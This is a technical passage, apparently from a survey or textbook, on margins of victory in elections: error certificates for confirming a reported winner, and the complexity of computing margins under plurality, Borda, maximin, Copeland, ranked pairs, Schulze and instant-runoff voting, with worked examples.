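So far we have used the margin of the true histogram h, which suits someone designing a method who wants to know how accurate it must be. In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018) assume that this margin is at least some fixed fraction ε of the n votes and ask how many votes a pollster must sample to name the winner with a chosen probability. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, if a single voter can change the winner, the pollster has to look at every vote to avoid missing the decisive one.

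In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) similarly judge methods that add noise for privacy. For each method, they look for the smallest margin at which it returns the correct winner with high probability.

After an election, a promise about the true margin is much less useful. Calculating the true margin requires the true histogram, and anyone who had that would already know the winner. If the promise is false, the method can name the wrong candidate without warning.

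Fortunately, the observed histogram can take over the role of the true one. Let e be the observed histogram, already adjusted to a total of n, and suppose its L1 distance from the true histogram h is at most B. Then:

If B < 2F(e), the observed winner is the true winner.

To prove this, suppose h had a different winner from e. Then h would be one of the histograms considered in the definition of F(e), and turning e into h would move a weight of ½ d(e, h). So F(e) ≤ ½ d(e, h) ≤ B/2, which contradicts B < 2F(e).

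Everything in this test except B comes from the observed counts. The test requires no assumption about the true margin, but the error must actually be no larger than B. A large observed margin is not enough on its own to confirm the winner, because a badly faulty count can give the wrong candidate a landslide.

Often the actual error is only probably within B. If the method that produces B gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time, the test certifies a wrong winner at most 5% of the time, because it can do so only when the actual error exceeds B. This holds however close the election is, but in a close election the test more often certifies no one.

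### How far an error can move the margin

The observed margin will usually differ from the true one, but not by much. Changing one ballot changes the whole-ballot margin by at most one. There are two cases:

- If the winner stays the same, anyone who wants a different winner can first change that ballot back and then make the changes that would have worked originally. The new margin is therefore at most the old margin plus one. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the old margin is at most the new margin plus one.
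- If the winner changes, then one ballot was enough to change it, and changing that ballot back would change it again. Both margins are 1.

Hillebrand and colleagues use this fact to decide how much randomness their private methods need. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) use a more general version in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*. They measure the distance between two profiles as the share of ballots that differ. When one of the n ballots changes, the distance from a profile to any fixed set of profiles changes by at most 1/n. In the first case above, the fixed set contains all the profiles with a different winner.

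If one of the 34 abc ballots in the example becomes bac, a's lead under plurality falls from 9 to 7 and the margin falls from 5 to 4. So if the observed margin is 5 and officials know that at most three ballots are wrong, the true margin is at least 2.

Likewise, moving a weight of w changes the fractional margin by at most w. Let W be the largest weight that errors could have moved, which is half the L1 bound. If the true margin F(h) is greater than W, the observed winner is right. But certifying this from the observed counts requires the observed margin F(e) to be greater than W. Errors can lower F(e) to F(h) − W, so certification is guaranteed only if F(h) is greater than 2W, double the margin that ensures the observed winner is right.

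In the plurality example, F(h) is 4.5, so no error of size W = 3 can change the winner. But if a scanner has misread three of a's ballots as votes for b, the observed first-place counts are 37 for a and 34 for b. F(e) is then only 1.5, and the test fails even though a is the right winner. With W = 2, F(e) would be at least 2.5, so the test would always succeed.

### Errors that cannot matter

The L1 test can be far too cautious. Suppose a scanner swaps the second and third places on every ballot in the 100-ballot election. It reports (6, 34, 19, 12, 23, 6), which is at an L1 distance of 104 from the true counts, more than eleven times the plurality radius of 9. But the plurality winner doesn't change, because plurality uses only the first places, which are all correct.

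L1 distance counts every changed ballot equally, whether two neighbouring names are swapped or the whole ranking is reversed. Hadjibeyli and Wilson describe distances that count some changes as larger than others. The distance between two histograms is then the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. One of these distances counts swaps of neighbouring names, so changing abc to bac counts as 1 and changing abc to cba counts as 3. Another, designed for positional scoring rules, adds up the changes in the points that each candidate receives from a ballot. Under plurality, the distance from abc to bac is 2, but the distance from abc to acb is 0, so the scanner that swaps second and third places makes no error by this measure.

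It is often simpler to work with the scores directly. Suppose the rule elects the candidate with the highest score, and the reported score of each candidate x is within η(x) of the true score. The reported winner w is the true winner if, for every rival x,

reported score of w − reported score of x > η(w) + η(x).

The true score of w is at least its reported score minus η(w), and the true score of x is at most its reported score plus η(x). The inequality therefore ensures that w's true score is higher than x's.

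This test and the L1 test are error certificates, which are proved statements that the reported winner is right if the errors in the counts or scores stay below a stated bound. In the example, a leads b by 9 first places and c by 11. The score certificate therefore guarantees that a won if the error bounds for a and b add up to less than 9 and those for a and c add up to less than 11.

For plurality, knowing the errors in the first-place totals is at least as useful as knowing the L1 distance. Each total is a sum of counts from the histogram, so errors in the counts can cancel in the totals but can't grow. If the L1 distance is less than 9, the errors in the totals for a and b also add up to less than 9.

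Scores also handle missing ballots better, because the totals don't have to match. Suppose 7 of 100 ballots are missing and a leads b by 9 among the other 93, with c further behind. The missing ballots can change the scores of a and any one rival by at most 7 combined, so a is certain to win. The L1 test can't establish this, because the raw error of 7 and the difference of 7 between the totals give a bound of 14 after rescaling, which exceeds the radius of 9 × 100/93, or about 9.7.

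With many candidates, estimating the whole histogram takes far more sampling than estimating only the scores a rule uses. Bhattacharyya and Dey use the whole histogram to give an upper limit on the number of votes to sample that works for any homogeneous rule. This limit grows with (m!)², which is about 13 trillion for ten candidates. Their limit for plurality doesn't depend on the number of candidates. For other rules, the useful scores may be points, pairwise margins or the vote totals in each round of IRV, and each kind needs its own certificate.

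### The procedure

For a homogeneous rule, the whole method is as follows.

1. Fix the voting rule, the tie-breaking order and the true number of ballots, n.
2. Add up the observed counts to get their total, N. If N differs from n, multiply every count by n/N.
3. Find the winner of the adjusted counts and their fractional margin, F. If the adjusted counts are whole numbers, the whole-ballot margin can take its place.
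4. Find a bound B on the L1 distance between the adjusted counts and the true ones. If the raw error is at most D, then B = D + |n − N| is enough.
5. If B < 2F, the observed winner is the true winner.
6. If not, look for tighter bounds on the scores that the rule actually compares, and check whether they are small enough to protect each lead.
7. If that fails too, the winner remains uncertified. This doesn't mean that the winner is wrong, only that settling the matter takes better counts or a better bound.

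Suppose 100 people voted in the example election, but the scanner reports 102 ballots, with counts of (35, 6, 12, 20, 6, 23). Officials establish that the scanner read at most four ballots twice or not at all. Each of these adds at most 1 to the raw error, so D is 4. The totals differ by 2, so B is 6. Multiplying by 100/102 gives the adjusted counts:

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
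|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 35 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 23 |
| Adjusted | 34.31 | 5.88 | 11.76 | 19.61 | 5.88 | 22.55 |

Under plurality, a has 40.20 first places, b has 31.37 and c has 28.43. Since a leads b by 8.82, F is 4.41 and the radius is 8.82. B is 6, which is less than the radius, so a is certainly the true winner.

Under IRV, the same counts elect b but don't certify the result. Candidate b leads c by only 2.94 in the first round. If more than 1.47 in weight moves from b to c, IRV eliminates b instead of c. F is therefore 1.47 and the radius is 2.94, well below 6.

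Step 6 can still determine the IRV winner. Suppose a separate check shows that each adjusted first-place total is within 1 of the truth. Then b's true lead over c is at least 0.94, and a's is much larger, so IRV eliminates c. In the final round, b leads a by 7.84 (53.92 to 46.08). Every ranking puts either a above b or b above a, so an error of one ballot in any count changes this lead by one. An L1 error of at most 6 therefore leaves b ahead by at least 1.84, and b is the true IRV winner.

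## Computing the margin for scoring and head-to-head rules

The third step of that procedure requires the margin of the adjusted counts, and how hard this is to compute depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, it takes little more than a subtraction. Under ranked pairs, no known method can always determine quickly whether changing a single ballot would change the winner. Xia established how hard the margin is to compute for most of the common rules and found fast approximations for two of the hard ones.

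### Scoring rules

Suppose w wins under a positional scoring rule, and x is a rival. Nothing hurts w's lead over x more than a ballot that ranks x first and w last, so every changed ballot should end up like that. The only remaining choice is which ballots to change. If a ballot gives w g more points than x, changing it shortens the lead by

g + s₁ − sₘ,

where s₁ and sₘ are the points for first and last place. The ballots with the largest g therefore help x the most.

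For each rival x, Xia's algorithm sorts the ballots by g and changes them from the top of the list until x catches w. The smallest number of changes across all rivals is the margin. A third candidate may overtake both w and x along the way, but this doesn't affect the result because w still loses.

In the 100-ballot election, b wins under Borda and leads a by 119 points to 98, a gap of 21. Every changed ballot should become acb, and the six kinds of ballot compare as follows:

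| Ballot | bca | bac | cba | abc | cab | acb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ballots | 19 | 12 | 23 | 34 | 6 | 6 |
| b's points minus a's | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Points closed by a change to acb | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with the bca ballots. The first five changes close the gap between a and b by 20 points, leaving b ahead by 109 to 108. The sixth puts a ahead by 110 to 107. Candidate c starts 36 points behind b and gains four points on b for every bac ballot changed to cab, so c needs nine changes to tie and ten to win. Since a needs only six, the margin is 6.

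With 19 bca ballots available, the algorithm never reaches the second-best kind. If there were only three bca ballots and the gap were still 21 points, those three would narrow it by 12, and three ballots of the second-best kind would close the remaining 9. That would produce a tie, which b wins, so a would need a seventh ballot.

The same order works when ballots can be split, except that the last change may involve only part of a ballot. The fractional margin here is 21/4 = 5.25.

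This algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Ballots with the same ranking have the same g, so the algorithm can also work directly from the non-zero entries of the histogram.

### Bucklin and plurality with runoff

A Bucklin score is a position on the ballot, not a sum of points, so there is no single lead to wear down. For each rival x and each position t, Xia's algorithm finds the fewest changed ballots that would do two things:

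- put x among the top t on more than half the ballots;
- leave w among the top t − 1 on no more than half.

The score of x is then at most t and that of w at least t, so w is no longer the only winner.

Changing some ballots can serve both goals, so these should be changed first. If x needs A more ballots, w must drop on B ballots, and p ballots can serve both goals, the number of changes is the largest of A, B and A + B − p. The algorithm can stop soon after t passes m/2, because some candidate must have a majority by then. Otherwise, the m candidates would fill at most mn/2 places in the top t, but there are tn such places, which is more than mn/2.

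All three candidates in the 100-ballot election have a Bucklin score of 2, and b wins through the tie-breaking order. To win, a rival must therefore score lower than b. Candidate a can do this by reaching 51 first places, which takes 11 changed ballots. Raising b's score to 3 would take 38, because b is among the top two on 88 ballots and would have to drop to 50. The margin is therefore 11, almost double the Borda margin, even though b won only on a tie-break. Under Xia's convention, which counts any change to the set of tied winners, the margin would be 4, because c drops out of the tie after losing four of its 54 places among the top two.

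Under plurality with runoff, w can lose in two ways, and the algorithm checks both for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The first check is whether k changed ballots can keep w out of the runoff. All k should be ballots that rank w first, changed to rank one of the two strongest rivals first. In the example, the margin is 2, as under IRV, because eliminating b requires moving two ballots from b to c.

The second check is whether a rival x can reach the runoff and beat w there. This requires keeping other candidates out and improving x's result against w, and changing a single ballot can sometimes do both. Suppose c is to beat b in the runoff. Candidate b leads c by 65 to 35, so c needs 16 changed ballots. If all 16 come from the abc group and become cab, a falls from 40 first places to 24 and misses the runoff, while c beats b by 51 to 49. Changing an acb ballot would help less, because it already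 ranks c above b. The algorithm therefore starts with ballots that rank an unwanted finalist first and w above x. If those run out, it changes other ballots that rank such a finalist first. It uses any remaining changes on ballots that rank w first.

### Bounds for maximin

Maximin scores each candidate by their worst pairwise margin and elects the one with the highest score. Changing one ballot moves any pairwise margin by at most two, so it can lower the winner's score and raise a rival's by at most two each. If the winner's score exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, at least Δ/4 ballots must change before a rival can catch up.

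Changing Δ/2 ballots is always enough. If y is the opponent against whom w does worst, we can change Δ/2 ballots that rank w above y so that they rank the runner-up first and w last. Each change lowers w's margin over y by two, so w's score falls by at least Δ, to the runner-up's original score or below. The runner-up only moves up on these ballots, so its score cannot fall. The margin therefore lies between Δ/4 and Δ/2.

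In the 100-ballot election, b scores 8 and a scores −8. The gap is 16, so between 4 and 8 ballots must change to produce a tie. The exact number is 4, because each ballot that moves a above b both lowers b's worst margin and raises a's. These bounds count a tie as a changed outcome. Hillebrand and colleagues add one ballot to the upper bound to cover rules with a fixed tie-breaking order, which makes the range 4 to 9. With the tie-breaking order b, a, c, the margin is 5.

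The corrected Oakland count is less obvious because it contains a cycle. Hutchinson beats Resnick by 256, Resnick beats Manigo by 599, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 48. The maximin scores are −48 for Hutchinson, −256 for Resnick and −599 for Manigo, so Hutchinson wins under maximin too, with a gap of 208 over Resnick. A tie therefore requires changing between 52 and 104 ballots. Hutchinson's worst opponent is Manigo, not the runner-up, but changing a single ballot can still affect both Hutchinson's and Resnick's scores. Changing a ballot with Hutchinson first to Resnick, Manigo, Hutchinson increases his loss to Manigo by two and reduces Resnick's loss to him by two. After 52 such changes, Hutchinson and Resnick both score −152.

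With more candidates, a challenger may have to reduce several large head-to-head defeats, and changing a ballot may help with only some of them. The margin of victory can then be larger than the lower bound.

### The relative margin for Copeland

A Copeland score doesn't reflect how close each comparison was. In the example, b has two points and a has one, and these scores would not change if b beat a by 80 instead of 8. The score gap is therefore a poor guide to how many ballots must change to alter the winner.

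For the Copeland rule, Xia uses a relative margin to bound the margin of victory from below. The relative margin of the winner w over a rival x is the smallest k for which x's Copeland score would be at least as high as w's if all of w's pairwise margins fell by 2k and all of x's rose by 2k. Changing k ballots can't shift any pairwise margin by more than 2k, so the margin of victory is at least the smallest relative margin over all rivals.

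For b and a, nothing changes until k = 4, when their comparison becomes a tie. Each then has a win and a tie, so their relative margin is 4. The relative margin for b and c is 5, because b would then lose to a and still beat c, while c would beat a and lose to b, leaving each with one point. The lower bound is therefore 4, which is exactly the number of ballots that produces a tie.

Real ballots may fall short of the ideal, because a ballot that already ranks w below some opponent can't lower w's margin over that opponent any further. The halving argument from the comparison of added and changed ballots helps here. It finds at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 ballots that together lower each of w's winning margins by at least two, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. As many again reduce each of x's defeats. Repeating both steps as many times as the relative margin requires gives an upper bound of

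2(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1) × the relative margin.

The factor is 6 with three candidates and 10 with ten. Xia considers this accurate enough for practical use, since most political elections have few candidates.

Certifying a winner requires only the lower bound, because the L1 test from the previous section remains valid if a smaller number replaces the fractional margin, though it then certifies fewer results. Moving a weight of W changes each pairwise margin by at most 2W, so Δ/4 is also a lower bound on the fractional margin under maximin. The relative margin gives a lower bound for Copeland in the same way, provided k can be fractional.

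### Why the exact margin is hard to find

Xia proves that for maximin and Copeland, it is NP-complete to decide whether the margin is at most a given number k. We can quickly check whether a proposed change to k ballots changes the winner. But if we could always find such a change in polynomial time when one exists, we could also solve in polynomial time every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

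The proof for maximin uses the exact cover by 3-sets problem. Given a list of triples drawn from, say, 18 objects, the task is to decide whether some six of them together contain each object exactly once. This problem is NP-complete when the number of objects can grow. Xia turns it into an election with one candidate for each object, plus a winner w and a challenger x.

Each triple becomes one ballot. It ranks w first, then the 15 objects outside the triple, then x, and finally the three objects in the triple. Further ballots bring the pairwise margins to the required values. They come in pairs that agree on one comparison and disagree on all the others, so each pair changes a single margin by two. They all rank x above more than three objects. The resulting margins are:

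- w beats x by 11;
- w beats every object by 15;
- every object beats x by 11.

The maximin scores are 11 for w, −11 for x and −15 for every object. The problem is to decide whether changing six ballots can stop w from being the only winner.

Changing six ballots can move any pairwise margin by at most 12. The score of w therefore stays at −1 or above, and the score of every object other than w and x stays at −3 or below, so only x can match or beat w's score. For x to reach −1, each of the 18 objects that beat it by 11 must end up beating it by at most 1. Each of these margins must therefore shrink by at least 10, which requires at least five of the six changed ballots to have originally ranked that object above x.

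A triple's ballot has three objects below x and the other ballots have more, so six ballots have at least 18 places below x. If none of the 18 objects can appear below x twice, all six ballots must come from triples, and these triples must contain every object exactly once. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, moving x to the top of the ballots for its six triples gives both w and x a score of −1. Six changes are therefore enough exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

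In this election, w beats x by 11, so at least six ballots must shift to change the winner, and the upper bound of half the gap is 11. The hard part is finding the exact number from 6 to 11. The hardness proof also needs the number of candidates to grow with the size of the puzzle, and this example already has 20.

Xia's proof for Copeland uses the same puzzle with one more candidate.

### Ranked pairs, Schulze and cup elections

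The margin is even harder to compute for ranked pairs. Xia proves that deciding whether it is 1 is NP-complete, at least for some fixed way of breaking ties. The same is true of IRV. A polynomial-time algorithm that always approximated the margin within a factor of less than two could distinguish a margin of 1 from a larger one, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The Schulze rule resolves cycles by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest margin in it, and a candidate wins if their strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. In the Oakland cycle, Manigo beats Hutchinson by 48. But Hutchinson beats Resnick by 256 and Resnick beats Manigo by 599, so Hutchinson has a chain of strength 256 to Manigo. He also beats Resnick directly by 256, while Resnick's only chain back has strength 48, so Hutchinson wins.

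A cup election is a knockout tournament with a schedule fixed in advance, where the majority decides each match. Reisch, Rothe and Schend (2014), in *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections*, prove that computing the margin is NP-complete for the Schulze rule and cup elections.

The proof for cup elections starts from a network of points joined by lines, where the problem is to find k points that together touch every line. Each line becomes a first-round match, decided by one vote, that must be reversed for the challenger to win. Each point becomes a ballot, and changing that ballot reverses the matches for all the lines that touch the point. So k changed ballots are enough exactly when k points touch all the lines.

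For the Schulze rule, Reisch and colleagues rely on an earlier proof about destructive bribery from Parkes and Xia's *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison Between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*. Parkes and Xia see the hardness of attacking ranked pairs as a reason to consider using it in practice.

Reisch and colleagues also study whether the margin is exactly k, which means that some set of k ballot changes changes the winner and no set of k − 1 does. Such a set is an easily checked proof of the first condition, but no comparably short proof is known for the second. They prove that this question is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine one claim of each kind, for Schulze, cup and Copeland elections.

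Much of the difficulty arises because one ballot affects many comparisons at once. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) studies a margin that counts individual comparisons instead of ballots. This margin suits a sports league, where someone can rig one match without touching the others. The paper gives polynomial-time methods for computing the current winner's margin under three rules, including Borda and Split Cycle, a rule that discards the weakest victory in every cycle. In the 100-ballot election under Borda, reversing one voter's preference between a and b closes the gap by two points, so a needs 11 reversals to win. Changing six ballots achieves the same result, because each changed ballot reverses three comparisons.

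### Splitting ballots

Some hard cases become easier when ballots can be split. In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) study bribery when an attacker can change any fraction of a group of identical voters. If a candidate wins whenever a set of linear inequalities holds, the attacker can find the cheapest bribe in polynomial time by solving a linear program, which minimises a sum subject to such inequalities. If the winning condition has several sets of inequalities, solving one program for each set is still fast as long as there aren't too many sets.

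The problem of making a chosen candidate the Condorcet winner while replacing as little of the electorate as possible is NP-complete with whole ballots, but can be solved in polynomial time if ballots can be split.

The same approach works for the fractional margin under maximin. For w to lose to x, w's margin over some opponent y must be no higher than x's margin over any opponent. For each choice of x and y, these conditions are linear inequalities. Every changed ballot can rank x first and w last, so the program needs only one variable for each kind of ballot, the amount of it to change. There are fewer than m² such programs, and the smallest of their answers is the fractional margin. The NP-completeness of maximin therefore comes entirely from the requirement to change whole ballots. This helps with certification, because the L1 test uses the fractional margin.

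Copeland doesn't fit this method. Koutecký and colleagues describe electorates in which a candidate beats just over half the rivals by 1, loses to the rest by 2, and still wins. If we combine two such electorates with different sets of beaten rivals, some of the narrow wins turn into losses and the candidate no longer wins. No single set of inequalities can cover both electorates without also covering their combination, so each needs its own set, which means at least 126 sets for ten candidates and 92,378 for twenty. This rules out the method when there are many candidates, but doesn't prove that the fractional Copeland margin is hard to compute.

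Computing the margin remains hard for some rules even when ballots can be split. Kemeny's rule, for example, elects the top candidate in the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences among the voters, and even finding this winner is hard.

### Elections with few candidates

All these hardness results allow the number of candidates to grow without limit. With few candidates, the problem is much easier, because ballots with the same ranking are interchangeable. In the 100-ballot election, there are about 75 million ways to choose five ballots, but only 252 ways to decide how many of the five come from each of the six rankings. For maximin or Copeland, a program could try all 252 for each rival in a fraction of a second, changing each chosen ballot to rank the rival first and the winner last.

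When the margin is larger, an integer program, which is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers, can replace this search. For maximin, the programs are the same as those for split ballots, with at most 6 variables for three candidates, 24 for four and 120 for five. For Copeland, one can list every combination of wins, ties and losses for w and x and solve one program for each combination in which w would no longer win. With five candidates, w and x take part in seven comparisons, so there are at most 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations for each rival.

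In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (2009), Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra study bribery under scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates. They use Lenstra's theorem that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time. In *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (2018), Knop, Koutecký and Mnich note that algorithms based on this theorem are often impractical even for very few candidates, because their guaranteed running time is doubly exponential in the number of candidates, m. Their method works for scoring rules, Copeland, maximin and Bucklin, among others. Its running time grows with n³ or n⁴, depending on the rule, multiplied by a factor that depends only on m.

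That factor is still enormous, at 2 raised to a power of order m⁶ log m, where m⁶ is 15,625 for five candidates. The result shows that the problem's difficulty doesn't come from the number of voters, but it doesn't guarantee that the margin of a particular election can be computed in a reasonable time. In practice, integer-programming software often runs far faster than such worst-case bounds.

Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) prove a similar result for Schulze and ranked pairs in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*. Their algorithms run in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates, and the exponent of the input size doesn't depend on that number.

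Having few candidates makes computation easier only when every vote counts equally. When votes have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, two ballots with the same ranking are no longer interchangeable. According to *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017), such problems are then typically NP-hard even with a small, fixed number of candidates.

Often an auditor doesn't need to compute the exact margin. If w is the Condorcet winner and w's narrowest victory is by D votes, changing fewer than D/2 ballots leaves w ahead of everyone, so w still wins under maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and cup elections. In the 100-ballot election, D is 8, so b is safe under all five rules unless at least four ballots change. The fractional margin is also at least D/2, which gives an L1 radius of at least 8. An auditor can calculate this bound in seconds for any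 number of candidates, even under ranked pairs. The bound doesn't apply when there is no Condorcet winner, and it can be lower than the true margin when there is one.

The thesis *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) points out that efficient sampling methods can estimate the margin under maximin and Copeland, even though computing it exactly is NP-hard.

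### Error certificates based on the margin

People who estimate an election result often know roughly how far off the scores might be, but not how many ballots that corresponds to. Hillebrand and colleagues relate score error to ballot count for several rules. They needed these results to analyse methods that add noise for privacy, but the proofs hold for errors from any source. Below, M is the whole-ballot margin of the true election, η is the largest possible error in any candidate's first-place total, and ζ is the largest possible error in any pairwise margin.

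**Plurality.** If the estimates name the wrong winner, then M ≤ η + 1.

To prove this, let w be the true winner and x the candidate with the highest estimated score. Each estimate is off by at most η, and x's estimated score is at least w's, so w's true lead over x, L, is at most 2η. Changing a ballot from w to x shortens this lead by two, so changing ⌊L/2⌋ + 1 ballots, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, shortens it by more than L and puts x ahead of w. The winner has then changed, so M ≤ ⌊L/2⌋ + 1 ≤ η + 1.

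The plurality margin in the 100-ballot election is 5, so a is certain to win as long as every first-place total is wrong by less than 4. The score certificate in the previous section allows any error below 4.5 because it uses the actual lead of 9. The certificate based on M is slightly weaker because a margin of 5 could also come from a lead of 8, if the winner also wins ties, and errors of 4 in opposite directions can erase that lead.

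**Plurality with runoff.** If the estimates name the wrong winner, then

M ≤ 2 + max(2η, η + ζ/2).

The two terms correspond to the two ways the estimates can go wrong. First, they may leave the true winner out of the runoff. Changing at most η + 1 ballots for each of the two estimated finalists would also exclude the winner. Second, the estimates may pick the wrong opponent and then misjudge the final round. Changing at most η + 1 ballots would bring that opponent into the runoff, and changing at most ζ/2 + 1 would reverse the final comparison.

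The constant 2 makes this certificate useless for the 100-ballot election, where M is only 2, but the constant hardly matters in a large election. If M is 500, every first-place total is within 100 of the truth, and every pairwise margin is within 300, then the bound is 2 + 250 = 252, so the estimated winner is correct.

**Condorcet.** Hillebrand and colleagues treat "no winner" as a possible outcome when nobody beats every rival. They prove two bounds:

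- If w is the Condorcet winner, M is at most 1 plus w's smallest pairwise margin over any rival.
- If there is no Condorcet winner, then for every candidate c, M ≤ 1 + 3 log₂ m + 3L(c), where L(c) is the largest pairwise margin of any rival over c.

Both lead to error certificates. If w is the Condorcet winner but the estimates don't show w beating everyone, one of w's true pairwise margins is at most ζ, so M ≤ ζ + 1. If there is no Condorcet winner but the estimates show c beating everyone, no rival's true margin over c exceeds ζ, so M ≤ 1 + 3 log₂ m + 3ζ.

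The second bound is weaker because c has to defeat every rival at once, and one ballot may help against only some of them. The proof gives each rival a weight that grows quickly with the number of votes c still needs against that rival. At every step, moving c to the top of some ballot reduces the total weight by at least a quarter, which produces the logarithm in the bound.

Hillebrand and colleagues list Condorcet among the rules whose margin can be computed in polynomial time. This is clearly true when there is a Condorcet winner, because the margin is then half the winner's smallest pairwise margin, rounded up. When there is no Condorcet winner, the margin is the fewest ballots that must change for some candidate to beat every rival. Koutecký and colleagues list the version of this problem with a chosen candidate as NP-complete for whole ballots.

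**Maximin.** If Δ is the gap between the two highest maximin scores, then

(M − 1)/2 ≤ Δ/4 ≤ M.

If every estimated pairwise margin is off by at most ζ and the estimates give the wrong winner, then M ≤ ζ + 1. Each maximin score is also off by at most ζ, so the true gap between the two candidates is at most 2ζ, and the first inequality gives M ≤ Δ/2 + 1 ≤ ζ + 1. In the 100-ballot election, M is 5, so b is safe if every pairwise margin is off by less than 4. Here too, using the scores directly gives a better bound. The gap is 16, so b is safe for any error below 8.

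These certificates use the true margin, but the observed margin also works, as with the L1 test. If the observed counts are whole ballots, we can treat them as the election and the unknown true scores as the estimates. An observed plurality margin above η + 1 then proves that the observed winner is the true winner. Unlike the L1 test, this doesn't require the observed and true totals to match.

The table summarizes the results for each rule. "Fast" means polynomial time for any number of candidates. For the last four rules, the final column applies when w beats every rival, and D is w's smallest pairwise margin.

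| Rule | Exact whole-ballot margin | Fast approximation | A wrong winner is possible only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Fast | Not needed | M ≤ η + 1 |
| Other scoring rules | Fast | Not needed | Score gap ≤ twice the largest score error |
| Bucklin | Fast | Not needed | – |
| Plurality with runoff | Fast | Not needed | M ≤ 2 + max(2η, η + ζ/2) |
| Condorcet, with a winner | Fast | Not needed | M ≤ ζ + 1 |
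| Maximin | NP-complete | Within a factor of 2 | M ≤ ζ + 1 |
| Copeland | NP-complete | Within a factor of 2(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1) | D ≤ ζ |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete, even for a margin of 1 | None within a factor below 2, unless P = NP | D ≤ ζ |
| Schulze | NP-complete | – | D ≤ ζ |
| Cup | NP-complete | – | D ≤ ζ |

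## Computing the margin under instant-runoff voting

IRV is missing from that table because its margin depends on every round of the count. The margin in the 100-ballot election is only 2, because b leads c by 31 to 29 in the first round. Changing two bca ballots to cba eliminates b, and a then beats c by 52 to 48. People often read the margin off the last round alone, which b wins by 54 to 46, and that would suggest that five ballots have to change for a to win.

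In their paper on exact IRV margins, Blom and colleagues define the last-round margin as half the difference between the last two tallies, rounded up. If the adversary settles ties, this figure can be higher than the true margin but never lower. The adversary can swap the winner and the runner-up on that many of the ballots that count for the winner in the last round. While both are in the race, no other candidate gains or loses a vote. So either the winner is eliminated early, or the same two candidates meet in the last round and the runner-up at least ties.

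In the 2011 election for the seat of Balmain in New South Wales, 2,477 votes separated the last two candidates, a Liberal and a Green, so the last-round margin was 1,239. But only 775 votes separated the Greens from Labor in an earlier round, so 388 changed ballots could have changed the winner. Many places order an automatic recount when the last-round margin is small, so they can miss a close election of this kind.

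Blom and colleagues compared the two margins in 29 American elections and in the 93 contests of the 2015 New South Wales state election. The last-round margin was wrong in three of the American elections and four of the Australian ones:

| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Last-round margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lismore, 2015 | 6 | 47,208 | 1,173 | 209 |
| Aspen City Council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 162 | 35 |
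| Pierce County Assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 3,650 | 1,111 |
| Oakland City Council, District 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 684 | 386 |
| Maitland, 2015 | 6 | 47,933 | 5,446 | 4,012 |
| Ballina, 2015 | 7 | 47,865 | 1,267 | 1,130 |
| Willoughby, 2015 | 6 | 47,370 | 10,247 | 10,160 |

The last-round margin is therefore usually right, but in Lismore it was more than five times too high.

### The cost of one elimination order

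The exact method of Magrino and colleagues depends on solving a simpler problem: finding the fewest ballot changes that would produce a given complete elimination order. A linear program can do this by minimising the number of changed ballots. For each possible ranking, its variables are the number of ballots changed from that ranking and the number changed to it. The total number of ballots must stay the same, and in each round the candidate due to be eliminated must have no more votes than any other remaining candidate. If the variables must be whole numbers, it is an integer program.

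With three candidates, there are six elimination orders, and b wins in two of them. The costs of the other four in the 100-ballot election are:

| First out | Second out | Winner | Whole ballots, ties broken in the order b, a, c | Split ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | b | a | 5 | 4 |
| b | c | a | 2 | 1 |
| b | a | c | 3 | 2 |
| a | b | c | 16 | 15 |

The smallest number in each column is the margin, so the whole-ballot margin is 2 and the fractional margin is 1, as before. The linear program gives the fractional margin under any tie-breaking rule. If its solution relies on a tie, shifting a tiny extra weight towards ballots that give the same elimination order without ties breaks the tie.

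With partial rankings allowed, ten candidates give 9,864,100 possible kinds of ballot, far too many to give each its own variable. But Magrino and colleagues noticed that many kinds of ballot behave identically under a given elimination order. When the candidate a ballot counts for is eliminated, the ballot passes to the next candidate on it who is still in the race, skipping any already eliminated. A ballot can therefore be described by the list of candidates it counts for, and with ten candidates there are only 1,023 such lists.

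### Searching the orders

With ten candidates, 3,265,920 elimination orders end with a different winner, so solving a program for each would take far too long. Magrino and colleagues search them with branch and bound, which discards whole groups of orders at once. The search builds each order backwards from the last round, fixing the winner at the first level, the runner-up at the second, and so on.

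For a partial elimination order, the program runs on a reduced election with only the candidates named so far. Under IRV, tallies depend on which candidates remain, not on the order in which the others were eliminated. Any complete order with this ending therefore requires at least as many ballot changes as the ending requires in the reduced election. If that lower bound is at least as large as the smallest change already known, the search discards every order with that ending. The search starts with the last-round margin as its upper limit on the margin of victory.

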